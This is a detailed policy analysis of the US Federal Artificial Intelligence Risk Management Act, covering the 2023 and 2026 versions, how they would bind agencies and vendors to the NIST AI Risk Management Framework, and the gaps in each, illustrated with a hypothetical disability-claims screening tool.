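# The Federal AI Risk Management Act and the effort to require US agencies to use the NIST AI framework

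## The NIST framework and the case for making agencies use it

The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act is a bill in the US Congress. It would require federal agencies, and the companies that sell them artificial intelligence, to follow the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a set of guidelines that is now optional. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Department of Commerce that develops measurements, standards and guidelines, published the framework in January 2023. Two senators introduced the bill that November, and four members of the House followed in January 2024. Congress has not passed it. In May 2026, one of the four, Representative Ted Lieu, introduced a rewritten version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026).

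### Where the framework came from

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The Act was part of the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress passed over a presidential veto on 1 January 2021, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*. The relevant section, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, gave NIST two years to work with public and private organisations on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The framework had to cover methods for building and assessing such systems and mitigating their risks, and common definitions of terms such as explainability, safety and bias. Congress barred NIST from using it to require particular products or services.

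NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023, about three weeks past the two-year mark. More than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed to it over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. A presidential order of December 2020 had already set out principles for agencies' use of AI, and NIST later worked these into the framework.

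### One system, four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as the likelihood of an event combined with the severity of its consequences. It describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, "with harmful bias managed". The framework's core has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. These divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a short description of an outcome, such as "Privacy risk of the AI system [...] is examined and documented."

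Suppose a benefits agency buys a tool to screen disability claims. The tool reads each application and sends likely eligible claims to a queue for quick approval and doubtful ones to a queue for closer review by a human examiner.

Govern concerns the agency as a whole more than any single system, and most users would begin there. The agency keeps an inventory of its AI systems and adds the claims tool to it. Senior leaders take responsibility for the decision to deploy the tool. Staff who work with it get training, and a written policy specifies who oversees it and who may overrule it. Because a vendor supplies the tool, the agency also needs a contingency plan in case it fails, and a plan for retiring it safely.

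In the map function, agency staff work out what the tool is for and whom it could hurt. They document its purpose, the benefits law that applies, and the model's limits, such as rare conditions that hardly appear in its training data. The people most exposed are claimants, who will never use the software. Staff estimate how likely and how large each harm is, including non-monetary harms. For example, a claimant whose valid application lands in the doubtful queue may go weeks without income. Staff also examine components that the vendor got from others, such as a pre-trained language model. By the end, they should know enough to make a first decision about whether to proceed, and they may legitimately conclude that the job does not need AI.

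Measurement starts with the most significant risks identified in the mapping. Testers run the tool on claims like those the agency receives and count how often it flags a valid one. They compare those rates across groups, such as older and younger claimants. To interpret the tool's error rate, they also need a human baseline showing how often examiners get claims wrong, which NIST concedes is difficult to construct. Some assessors should be people who did not build the tool. Testing continues after launch and takes account of claimants' complaints and appeals. The agency documents any risks it cannot measure.

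In the Manage function, officials act on the results. They decide whether the tool does its job and whether to proceed, and they still consider non-AI alternatives such as more examiners or a simpler form. They can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each serious risk, and they document any risk that remains. If the tool wrongly flags older claimants, the agency might send all their applications to human examiners until the vendor fixes the model. Examiners need a way to override the tool, claimants need a way to appeal, and somebody must have the authority to switch the tool off. When the agency learns of errors, it tells the people affected.

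None of these steps sets a limit on how many claims can be wrongly flagged. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, so each organisation defines its own within existing legal requirements. Two agencies could follow the framework with equal care, and one could deploy a tool that the other rejects. Users may also choose among the subcategories, and NIST stated that the actions under them "do not constitute a checklist". A bill requiring agencies to "use" the framework therefore leaves open how much of it they must use.

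Profiles narrow the choice somewhat. A profile adapts the framework to one setting or application, according to the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. The benefits agency could write one for claims screening, describing how it manages the tool's risks now and how it wants to manage them, and then work on closing the gap. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a profile for generative AI, issued in July 2024, and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure, issued in April 2026.

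NIST is also revising version 1.0 of the framework, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary*. One of the six govern categories concerns workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, so the revision will probably change the core as well as the introductory text. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though it left legal definitions unchanged for now.

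### Why it is voluntary, and who can make it binding

The most obvious reason the framework is voluntary is that Congress put the word "voluntary" in the statute. NIST is also not a regulator, and it wrote the framework for organisations of every size in every sector, which makes it hard to set fixed thresholds that an inspector could enforce.

Federal agencies usually get obligations of this kind from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda direct how executive agencies manage technology and purchasing. OMB and NIST already work together on other kinds of risk. OMB's Circular A-123 covers how agencies manage risk across the whole organisation. After OMB updated it in 2026, NIST drafted a revision of its own guide to technology risk to reflect the changes, which it announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026).

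An OMB memorandum would bind the benefits agency but not the company that built the claims tool, which is bound by its contract. Federal contracts draw clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main body of rules for federal purchasing, which is written by a council of officials called the FAR Council. Under the 2023 bill, according to the one-page summary that the sponsors issued through the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, OMB would direct the agencies, the purchasing authorities would ensure that agencies buy AI systems that incorporate the framework, and NIST would develop ways of testing what they buy.

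### The bill and its sponsors' reasons

Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, introduced the bill as S. 3205 on 2 November 2023. Ripon Advance's *Moran's bipartisan bill sets AI risk management guidelines for federal agencies* names Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, as the lead original cosponsor. The House companion, H.R. 6936, followed on 10 January 2024. LegiScan's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2024* (2024) lists as its sponsors two Democrats, Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and two Republicans, Zach Nunn of Iowa and Marcus Molinaro of New York. Reuters, in *US lawmakers seek to regulate AI vendors to the government* (2024), called the proposal "modest in scope" but said it had a chance of becoming law because a Senate version already existed.

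The sponsors' summary lists three risks in federal use of AI. Agencies collect and process immense amounts of data about Americans, which endangers privacy and security. Outsiders cannot see how AI systems reach decisions, so it is hard to hold anyone accountable for them. A system may also rely on untrue or unverified data, with bad results for the people affected. All three risks could arise with the claims tool. It would hold medical records, a claimant might never learn why it flagged an application, and an error in an old file could cause a valid claim to be denied.

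The sponsors emphasized different parts of this case. Nunn made privacy the headline of his announcement, *Nunn Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans' Data* (Office of Rep. Zach Nunn, 2024). Molinaro spoke of closing cybersecurity gaps, and Moran mentioned privacy and the difficulty of verifying AI-generated data. Warner's emphasis was closer to the framework's logic. He wanted any AI that the government deploys to be fit for its purpose, extensively tested, and monitored for as long as it is in use.

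The sponsors also wanted to close a gap in the framework's use. Congress had ordered it for public and private organisations alike, and companies had adopted it, but agencies still had no duty to use it. In *Sens. Moran, Warner Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (Office of Sen. Jerry Moran, 2023), Moran argued that guidelines "already being utilized in the private sector" should apply to agencies too. Lieu saw "no reason why they shouldn't be applied to the federal government as well" in *Reps Lieu, Nunn, Beyer and Molinaro Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2024).

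The claim about companies has some support. Espinel (2023), who heads the software industry's trade association BSA, thanked senators in September 2023 for asking how its members were implementing the framework. But the sponsors gave no figures on how many firms used it or how thoroughly, and a firm that adopts a handful of the 72 subcategories can fairly say it uses the framework. Adoption also shows only that the framework is workable, not that it makes systems safer, and in 2023 NIST listed evaluating the framework's effectiveness among its future activities. The sponsors were asking Congress to require a method that looked sensible and had broad support before anyone had measured its results.

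### Who endorsed it, and on what ground

Seven endorsers supplied statements for the Senate announcement: the software companies Workday, Microsoft and Okta; the Enterprise Cloud Coalition, an industry group; Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models; IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers; and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University. The House announcement included statements from the same seven, in nearly the same words.

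Workday, Microsoft and Okta all sell software to federal agencies, so the bill would regulate them as suppliers. Only Workday described itself as a user of the framework, "a long-standing champion and early adopter". IEEE-USA, whose parent body writes technical standards, has a different stake. It recommended that agencies use "standards, like those developed by IEEE". Narayanan spoke as an academic with no product to sell. Microsoft's statement was the least substantive of the seven. The company called the framework widely recognised and said that adopting it would advance the technology safely, but did not explain how.

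Workday argued that if the government buys only from companies that follow the framework, the private sector will take notice and trust in AI will grow. Beyer hoped that federal adoption would encourage other organisations to adopt similar standards, and Hugging Face expected the bill to spread shared knowledge, tools and good practices beyond government. Such influence is plausible for products that companies sell in much the same form to public and private customers, but less so for a tool that a contractor builds for one agency.

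Using federal buying power this way would burden some vendors more than others. The think tank R Street judged in *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023/2024* (2024) that the bill could improve the safety and security of federal AI, but warned that smaller vendors who lack the resources to comply might be unable to compete with larger ones. Companies that already follow the framework stand to gain from a rule that makes their rivals follow it. This does not refute Workday's argument, but it is a reason to give large suppliers' endorsements less weight than their number suggests.

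Other endorsers wanted a shared method. Axios reported in January 2024 that industry groups and academics were pressing for the bill partly to standardise how organisations mitigate risk. The Enterprise Cloud Coalition expected standard practices to make government AI more reliable and secure. Okta's head of US federal affairs valued compatibility between technical standards and welcomed a statute that would add legislative authority to President Biden's October 2023 executive order. Shared standards appeal to suppliers with many federal customers because meeting one set of expectations costs less than meeting a different set at every agency.

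IEEE-USA went further and praised the framework as "a useful checklist for agencies", although NIST had written that it was not a checklist. A checklist would give vendors the uniformity they want, but the framework lets each user set its own risk tolerance and choose much of what to apply, so agencies could all comply and still require different things of the same product. Uniformity would have to come from whatever OMB, NIST and the purchasing authorities added.

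Narayanan's argument was about expertise and depends least on the framework's merits. He wrote that buying AI is difficult because evaluating it is complex and government often lacks people who can do it, while the decisions agencies hand to these systems are consequential. He praised the bill for trying to strengthen expertise and evaluation along with risk management. The benefits agency, for example, could adopt all 72 subcategories and still have nobody on staff who could tell whether the vendor's accuracy figures for the claims tool were sound.

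## What the 2023 bill would require of agencies and vendors

The Senate version of the bill, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* (S. 3205), mostly directs NIST, OMB and the purchasing authorities to write rules, and contains few rules about AI itself. Several of the deadlines start only when another body has finished its part.

The bill's definitions give those rules a wide reach. It takes its definition of AI from the 2020 Act that ordered the framework. *Bills in US Congress Would Require Federal Agencies and Vendors to Implement* (2024), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reproduces that definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This includes both the claims tool and an email spam filter. The bill defines the framework as NIST's 2023 document "or any successor document",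 so NIST's revisions would bind agencies without another vote in Congress. If NIST dropped the category on workforce diversity, for example, agencies' obligations would shrink.

### Thirty months from enactment to purchasing rules

The bill would give NIST a year from enactment to issue guidance on how agencies should build the framework into their management of AI risk. OMB would then have 180 days to issue guidance requiring agencies to do so. The FAR Council would have another year after OMB's guidance to write the purchasing rules. If each body used all its time, NIST would finish at month 12, OMB at about month 18 and the FAR Council at about month 30.

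| Latest date after enactment | Who acts | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | NIST | Study of existing and forthcoming standards for testing AI purchases |
| Month 6 | OMB | Initiative to provide agencies with AI experts |
| Month 6 | NIST | Meeting of interested parties to develop testing standards |
| Month 12 | NIST | Guidance for agencies, including standards for suppliers |
| Month 12 | Comptroller General | Study of the framework's impact on agencies' use of AI |
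| Month 12 | OMB | First report to Congress on agencies' conformity |
| Month 18 | OMB | Guidance requiring agencies to use the framework |
| Month 30 | FAR Council | Purchasing rules and contract clauses |
| No date | Agency heads | Policies and practices that conform to the framework |
| No date | Administrator of Federal Procurement Policy | Draft contract language |

Under S. 3205, the purchasing rules are due a year after "the issuance of guidance pursuant to subsection (b)(1)", which covers OMB's guidance. Mayer Brown says they are due "within a year of enactment", and R Street counts both the FAR Council's year and OMB's 180 days from enactment. Both are wrong about the purchasing rules. A vendor planning around Mayer Brown's date would expect the rules up to 18 months too early.

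The official text of the House bill, H.R. 6936, matches the Senate's in every operative provision, including the deadline, and repeats a misprint, "risks to people and the plant". The short titles give different years, and the House sent its bill to two committees, while the Senate used one. Both bills place the same duties on vendors, although the Office of Representative Ted Lieu announced guidelines for "federal agencies and vendors" and the headline of the Senate announcement mentioned only the federal government.

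The deadlines depend on one another, so a delay at NIST would delay every later step. The bill sets no fallback date in case NIST issues its guidance late.

Each agency head must bring "any policy, principle, practice, procedure, or guideline" on AI into line with the framework and with OMB's guidance, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so. An agency could start with the framework on the day of enactment, or it could reasonably wait until month 18 for OMB's guidance.

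The bill's first evaluations are due too early to measure the law's effects. Within a year of enactment, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, must complete a study of the framework's impact, and OMB must submit its first report. By then NIST may have only just issued its guidance, and OMB would have six months left to write its own. The auditors could still examine agencies that had adopted the framework voluntarily or under other rules. OMB must report again at least every three years, so Congress would get a more useful report by month 48. The Comptroller General's study happens only once, which is a real loss because nobody had measured the framework's results when the sponsors proposed to require it.

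### One sale, from attestation to contract

Suppose the company that makes the claims tool offers it to the benefits agency in the fourth year after enactment, when all the rules should exist.

Before an agency may buy from a company, the company must attest that it meets standards set out in NIST's guidance. Those standards must be consistent with the framework and with OMB's Circular A-119, which directs agencies to prefer standards from private standards bodies over ones the government writes for itself. They must also address risks that could endanger "people and the planet". An attestation is a formal statement, and the bill does not require an outside audit to support it. It also makes no exception for harmless products, so a company that sells only spam filters would have to attest too.

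The Administrator of Federal Procurement Policy, an OMB official, would draft contract language that commits suppliers to "certain actions that are consistent with the framework". The bill does not specify the actions, as both Mayer Brown and R Street pointed out, so the Administrator would decide on them in consultation with NIST. For the claims tool, they might include retesting after each update or telling the agency promptly about faults.

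The contract must also give the agency "appropriate access to data, models, and parameters", enough for it to test the product properly. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and NIST's director defines what access is appropriate. This access is probably the most valuable thing the agency would get from the bill. Its testers could run the model on old claims with known outcomes and compare its errors for older and younger claimants, without relying on the vendor's figures.

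The vendor may be unable to provide all of it. If it built the tool on another company's language model, it may use that model over the internet without holding the parameters, and would then need the other company's cooperation. Federal contractors already deal with this kind of problem, as Tillipman explained in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026). They write the government's conditions into their agreements with suppliers, so a model developer can face federal requirements without signing a federal contract.

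Finally, the FAR rules must provide for "risk-based compliance with the framework". This suggests that the claims vendor would have to do more than the spam-filter company, but the bill does not define levels of risk. Congress was more specific about information security in 2002, when it ordered NIST to define risk categories and minimum requirements for each. NIST sorted federal systems into low, moderate and high impact. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) examines the government's cybersecurity rules for suppliers for lessons about buying AI, and recommends similar categories for AI. Schoemaker, a US Air Force officer, was then a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

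If the sale took place in month 20, NIST's standards and OMB's guidance might be in force while the FAR clauses were still ten months away. The bill also has no rule for existing contracts. If the benefits agency bought the claims tool before enactment, the vendor could keep supplying it on the old terms, but the agency would still have to make its own use of the tool comply with the new requirements.

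### Experts and testing

The bill addresses Narayanan's worry about expertise by requiring OMB to set up an initiative within 180 days, in consultation with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. The initiative would recruit experts from several disciplines to help agencies develop, buy, use and assess AI. The benefits agency could ask for an expert to check the vendor's accuracy figures. But agencies would get help only if they request it, and the bill does not specify how many experts to recruit.

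The bill requires NIST only to "recommend training" for the agencies' own buyers. Schoemaker's account of the Defense Department suggests this is too weak. Cybersecurity rules for defense suppliers became mandatory in 2017, but the department did not formally require training for its own staff until 2020. Its inspector general reported in 2023 that staff were not completing the training consistently.

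NIST's testing duties would be more ambitious. After studying existing standards, it would have to bring interested parties together to develop voluntary consensus standards for test, evaluation, verification and validation, the checks that show whether an AI system works as specified and suits its intended use. When those standards are ready, or "within 1 year" if that is sooner, NIST would have to develop testing methods and establish the resources to carry out tests. The bill does not specify when that year begins. NIST would then have to "monitor and review all" testing of the AI that agencies buy, and to advise agency heads about risks. Its advice would not be binding, so the benefits agency could buy the claims tool even if NIST warned that it was unsafe.

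It is unclear whether NIST could review all that testing. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, more than double the 2024 figure, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the 2025 total at five times that of 2023, but cautions that agencies compile these inventories themselves and are sometimes unsure what to include. Agencies build some of these tools in-house instead of buying them, but the count still gives a rough idea of the workload.

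NIST's budget is small by comparison. Congress gave it $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). If NIST spent all $55 million on reviews, it would have about $15,000 for each reported use. For comparison, Schoemaker cites a Defense Department estimate of $37,000 a year for one supplier's cybersecurity assessment and certification.

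CAISI had completed just over 40 assessments of AI models by May 2026, according to Tillipman. These were technical evaluations of advanced models, which take far more work than reading another party's test report. But CAISI's present job does not include reviewing every federal AI purchase, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who is sponsoring a bill to write CAISI into law, thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year, FedScoop reported. With roughly its current budget, NIST could check a sample of the testing or concentrate on the riskiest systems, but it could not examine all of the testing carefully. S. 3205 authorises no money for this or any other duty it creates.

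### The national security exemption

The bill exempts national security systems, which are federal information systems used for intelligence, military and similar functions. R Street objected that a "blanket exception" could harm security because these systems often handle sensitive or classified information. It recommended that national security agencies at least conduct an internal audit or compliance check against the framework.

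The exemption covers individual systems, not whole agencies, and the statute that defines national security systems leaves out routine administrative ones such as payroll. The Defense Department would therefore have to apply the framework to an ordinary AI payroll tool. But R Street's objection still applies to a system that helps analysts choose military targets, because the bill would require nothing in place of the framework.

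The exemption is also narrower than R Street's description suggests. It applies only to "this subsection", which covers the NIST and OMB guidance, the attestations, the draft contract language and the agencies' duty to conform. The FAR rules and NIST's testing duties are in other subsections, which have no exemption, apparently because of a drafting slip. Read literally, the bill would let an intelligence agency ignore OMB's guidance for a targeting system, but FAR clauses would still apply to the purchase and NIST would still have to review the system's testing.

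### Who would check, and what happens on a breach

The bill does not specify who would verify an attestation. R Street noted that it has no enforcement mechanism and guessed that the job might fall to procurement offices, which Narayanan thought often lacked the necessary expertise.

The Defense Department's experience shows the risk of letting suppliers attest to their own compliance, as it first did for cybersecurity. Schoemaker describes a 2019 audit of nine contractors that found many missing controls, including some of the most basic. In 2022 the department reported that audits of 117 suppliers had found hundreds of unmet requirements. In a survey of 300 defense suppliers that year, 70 percent claimed compliance based on a self-assessment, but only 13 percent met the minimum requirements. Some of those companies may have misunderstood the rules rather than lied, but an agency still could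 not have relied on their claims.

S. 3205 has no penalty for a false attestation, but the False Claims Act allows the government to recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. In June 2026 LOGZONE, a Navy contractor, settled allegations that it had failed to implement NIST security controls that its contracts required, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*. The company had given itself a perfect score of 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors gave it -170 on a scale that runs down to -203. The settlement involved no finding of liability.

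The claims vendor could face a similar case, but it would be harder to prove. LOGZONE's contracts required specific security controls, and a government office existed to score them. The AI framework has no passing score, and its users choose much of what to apply. Almost any company could truthfully attest to meeting NIST's standards if they only required suppliers to "consider" the risk of bias. An investigator could check compliance with a more specific requirement, such as measuring error rates by age group and giving the results to the buyer. Schoemaker thought that NIST would have to revise the framework, or write a separate document with mandatory requirements, before the government could impose it on suppliers. The bill requires standards for suppliers but lets NIST decide how precise to make them.

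The agency could also enforce compliance through its contract. Tillipman cites the Department of Energy, which told its contracting officers to treat compliance with a different set of AI principles as "material" to award and payment and warned that violations could end a contract. FAR clauses under S. 3205 could work the same way. The bill would not give a claimant harmed by the tool any new right to sue.

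The duties on agencies are weaker still. Under the bill, an agency that ignored the framework would lose no funding and face no penalty. OMB would report to Congress every three years on the agency's conformity to the framework, and OMB and the congressional committees could press the agency to improve.

### The cost to vendors, and box-ticking

Vendors would have to pay to meet the standards. R Street expected them to spend money on new policies and procedures, and Mayer Brown warned that those that did not comply could lose their eligibility for federal AI contracts. Neither estimated the cost. The closest figures come from the Defense Department's cybersecurity programme, in which a self-assessment costs a company about $14,300 a year, compared with $37,000 for assessment and certification. These figures exclude the cost of the security measures themselves. Such sums would be minor for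 a large software company but could matter to a ten-person firm with one federal customer.

IEEE-USA anticipated this objection in its endorsement, which the Office of Sen. Jerry Moran published. It wrote, "Required compliance does not interfere with competitiveness", and argued that the framework gives companies a clear "how-to". That is plausible for a firm that doesn't know what agencies expect, but IEEE-USA offered no evidence about costs, and the bill doesn't define the required actions. The bill's most useful provision for small firms orders NIST to develop profiles for them. A profile could identify which parts of the framework matter for a product like the ten-person firm's, but the firm would still have to attest and pay for testing.

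Some vendors may prefer the NIST framework to other contract terms. When GSA proposed its own AI contract terms in 2026, a trade group called ADI urged it to align them with the framework and to limit vendors' liability for how their systems perform, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s Proposed AI Contract Policy Faces Resistance From Tech Sector*. This suggests ADI's members worry less about following the framework than about having to guarantee results.

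Another objection is that attestations produce paperwork instead of safety. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reached that conclusion about a similar requirement for ordinary software. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) explains that two memoranda from the Biden administration had required agencies to obtain attestations of secure development practices before using a company's software. OMB cancelled both in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), writing that they "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Agencies may still ask for the attestations, but each now decides what assurance it needs.

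OMB's memorandum presents no data on how well the software attestations worked, though the Defense Department's audits support OMB's suspicion of them. Schoemaker, however, concluded from those audits that the government should keep the requirements and pay for audits where the risk is high. Outside auditors would do the assessments, and officials would make the final decision. The government already buys cloud services this way. He thought the approach could suit AI because an auditor would examine a single product, such as the claims tool, rather than a company's entire operations. He also accepted that universal audits are impractical. After suppliers protested, the Defense Department cut the number it planned to audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

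Schoemaker's approach seems better for AI, because leaving each agency to design its own checks demands the most from agencies with the least expertise. S. 3205 partly follows this approach by combining attestations with access for testing, but it does not require anyone to use that access before a purchase.

R Street's *Cybersecurity Score* (2024) rated the bill "cyber positive" despite its gaps. It valued the attestations, more consistent standards across agencies and continual updates to testing methods. It also argued that a statute would be harder to undo than an executive order, which a later president can rescind. OMB's use of a short memorandum to end the software attestations supports that argument. Under S. 3205, OMB could not cancel the requirement to use the framework, but it would still write the guidance, and an unenthusiastic OMB could ask very little of agencies.

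## How the 2026 version changes the obligation

Representative Lieu introduced the rewritten bill, H.R. 8819, on 14 May 2026, with Nunn and Beyer as cosponsors. The House record describes it as a bill "To require Federal agencies to use" the NIST framework, and FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill* describes it the same way.

The U.S. House of Representatives draft that FedScoop posted assigns every duty to the director of NIST. NIST would develop standards consistent with the framework, decide when they are ready, and send them to the Secretary of Commerce to issue under an existing law, section 11331 of title 40 of the U.S. Code. Agencies would have to follow a standard only if the Secretary made it compulsory.

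The draft dates from 3 March 2026, ten weeks before Lieu introduced the bill, so some clauses may have changed. Its short and long titles match the official record, and FedScoop's account of the introduced bill mentions the same training provision and exemption for national security systems. A tag at the top of the draft refers to H.R. 6936, the 2024 House bill. The old title probably carried over from that bill when the drafters replaced the text.

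### What the rewrite removes and adds

| Subject | 2023 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | Must bring AI policies into line with the framework and OMB's guidance | Must follow only the standards that the Secretary of Commerce makes compulsory |
| OMB | Must issue guidance requiring agencies to use the framework | Advises NIST as it writes standards |
| NIST | Must issue guidance within a year | Must develop standards with minimum requirements, at no set date |
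| Vendors | Must attest that they meet NIST's standards | No attestation, but standards should allow conformity assessment |
| Contracts | Draft clauses, including access to data and models, and FAR rules | Nothing |
| Expertise | OMB initiative to supply experts; NIST recommends training | NIST recommends training and gives technical help where practicable |
| Testing of purchases | Study, standards and methods; NIST reviews all testing | Study if funds allow, then standards; no review of all testing |
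| Synthetic content | Nothing | Standards for authenticating, tracing and labelling it |
| Evaluation | One audit study and regular OMB reports | NIST evaluates its own standards and agencies' use of them |
| Deadlines | Up to 30 months from enactment to purchasing rules | One, for a report due 90 days after the testing study |

Under the 2026 version, the company that makes the claims tool would no longer have to attest to anything before a sale, and the benefits agency would no longer have a right to inspect the tool's data, models and parameters. NIST could write a testing standard that depended on such access, but the agency would have to negotiate for the access. Small vendors would lose the profiles that the 2023 bill required NIST to write for them.

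Some of the cuts are sensible. NIST would no longer have to review all testing of federal AI purchases, a task it could not have afforded. The spam-filter company would have no new paperwork until a binding standard covered its product. But standards could still cover ordinary products, because the bill's definition now includes any software, hardware or tool that operates even partly using AI.

The one remaining deadline is weak. NIST must report to two congressional committees within 90 days of reviewing existing standards for testing AI purchases, but the review has no due date, and NIST has to do it only "subject to the availability of appropriations". NIST's own testing standards come after the review. The bill authorises no money, so all of this work could be delayed indefinitely.

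The bill also requires NIST, "to the extent practicable", to write standards that enable conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product or process meets a standard. The bill does not specify whether the supplier, the customer or an independent auditor does the checking. The requirement still addresses the vague attestations possible under the 2023 bill. Nobody can test a product against an instruction to "consider" bias, so NIST would have to write firmer standards.

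The provisions on synthetic content are also new, and cover images, audio, text and other information that algorithms have generated or significantly modified. If the benefits agency used a language model to write its decision letters, a standard might require the agency to label them or record how it produced them. The standards would apply only to content that agencies and their contractors generate, so they would not stop a fraudster from faking a letter, though a good authentication method could help claimants recognise a real one.

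Finally, NIST would have to periodically assess whether its standards are effective and evaluate how well agencies apply them. This oversight would last longer than the single audit study in the 2023 bill, but NIST would be judging its own work.

### From NIST draft to binding rule

Section 11331 of Title 40 of the U.S. Code directs the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards and guidelines for federal information systems based on NIST's work. Security standards that set minimum requirements, or are otherwise necessary to improve security, must be binding. The Secretary makes other standards binding only as far as necessary "to improve the efficiency of operation or security" of those systems.

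Information security is an example of how binding standards can work. In 2002, Congress ordered risk categories for federal systems. NIST's low, moderate and high impact levels became a binding standard in 2004, and minimum security requirements followed in 2006. An agency assigns each system to a level and applies the controls NIST lists for that level. It may adopt stricter standards than the binding ones but not looser ones. The minimum requirements took more than three years, even though NIST already had long experience in the field.

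Suppose NIST drafts a standard for AI tools that screen benefit applications. Under the standard, an agency would have to measure how often a tool wrongly flags valid applications, and compare the rates for older and younger applicants, before using it. NIST would consult OMB and other agencies on the draft. It would also look for a suitable standard from a private body, because the bill asks for consistency with OMB's Circular A-119.

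The director of NIST then decides whether the standard is at "a readiness level sufficient for widespread adoption by Federal agencies". The bill gives no criteria for this decision. If the director thinks the standard is ready, NIST must send it to the Secretary of Commerce. If not, it remains a draft, and the bill gives no one outside NIST the power to make NIST send it.

The Secretary normally has six months to decide whether to issue a standard, and must coordinate with OMB and follow any direction from the President. The Secretary could make all or part of this standard compulsory, or issue it as voluntary. OMB would have further influence because a related provision, reproduced by CustomsMobile, has its director oversee the development and implementation of these standards.

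The President can also disapprove or modify a standard in the public interest, but cannot delegate this power. The government must promptly publish a notice in the Federal Register, and the Secretary must then withdraw or change the standard immediately.

If the standard takes effect, the benefits agency must test the claims tool before using it. Until 2002, the Secretary could waive a binding standard that would harm an agency's mission or cost it too much. Section 11331 of the U.S. Code no longer includes that power, so any exceptions would probably have to be in the standard itself. The law also covers systems that contractors operate on an agency's behalf, which would include the claims tool if a vendor hosted it for the agency. A vendor that only sold the software would have no direct duty, although the agency would probably demand test results from it.

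This process makes the 2026 bill easier for a hostile administration to defeat, so the bill loses much of the durability that R Street valued in the earlier version. The director, the Secretary or the President could each prevent a standard from binding anyone, without asking Congress. Under a willing administration, though, the newer bill could produce a stronger rule than the earlier version, because agencies would have to meet specific minimum requirements.

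### Whether section 11331 covers trustworthy AI

H.R. 8819 directs NIST to write standards for managing risks to the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. The framework uses that word for a long list of qualities, including fairness, privacy and explainability, but section 11331's test for making a standard binding mentions only efficiency and security.

Security standards for AI would easily meet the test. For example, an applicant might hide instructions in a form to trick the claims tool into approving it. A standard for preventing this would protect a federal system, so the Secretary would probably have to make it binding. Reliability standards fit reasonably well under efficiency, since each wrongly flagged claim wastes an examiner's time.

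Fairness tests are harder to justify on grounds of efficiency. Suppose a new version of the claims tool made no more errors than the old one but concentrated them on older claimants. It would be less fair but no less efficient. The law lets the Secretary decide what is necessary. A Secretary could require a comparison of errors by age, arguing that unfair errors cause appeals and rework, or could require only the error-rate test and leave the comparison optional.

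The legal basis for a binding privacy standard is weaker than it once was. Before 2002, the Secretary could make standards binding to improve the "security and privacy" of federal computer systems. Congress removed privacy as a ground that year and did not restore it when it rewrote the section in 2022. Opponents of a binding privacy standard for AI could cite that history, even though privacy was one of the sponsors' main reasons for the original bill.

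The bill also leaves a gap between two statutes. Section 11331 directs the Secretary to act on standards that NIST develops under section 20 of NIST's own statute. H.R. 8819 would instead put the AI standards in the defence act that became law in January 2021, and it does not amend section 11331. Congress's instruction to submit the standards "for promulgation under section 11331" is probably enough to let the Secretary issue them, but it does not change the test for making them binding. The six-month limit also refers to standards submitted under section 20, so a Secretary could claim to have no deadline for the AI standards.

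Congress could fix these problems by adding a sentence on AI trustworthiness to section 11331. Without it, the bill's strongest effect would be on AI security, where agencies already have binding rules for their information systems.

### The framework as a standards document

The House's bipartisan AI task force, which Lieu led with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had identified a weakness in the original plan. In its December 2024 report, quoted by FedScoop, the task force wrote that the framework "only sets the theoretical baseline" and "is not a standards document". Beyer was also a member, so two of the bill's three sponsors had served on the task force.

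The objection is serious for the 2023 bill, since an agency cannot easily show that it has complied with such an open-ended document. The 2026 bill addresses this by requiring NIST to write standards with minimum requirements before anything becomes compulsory.

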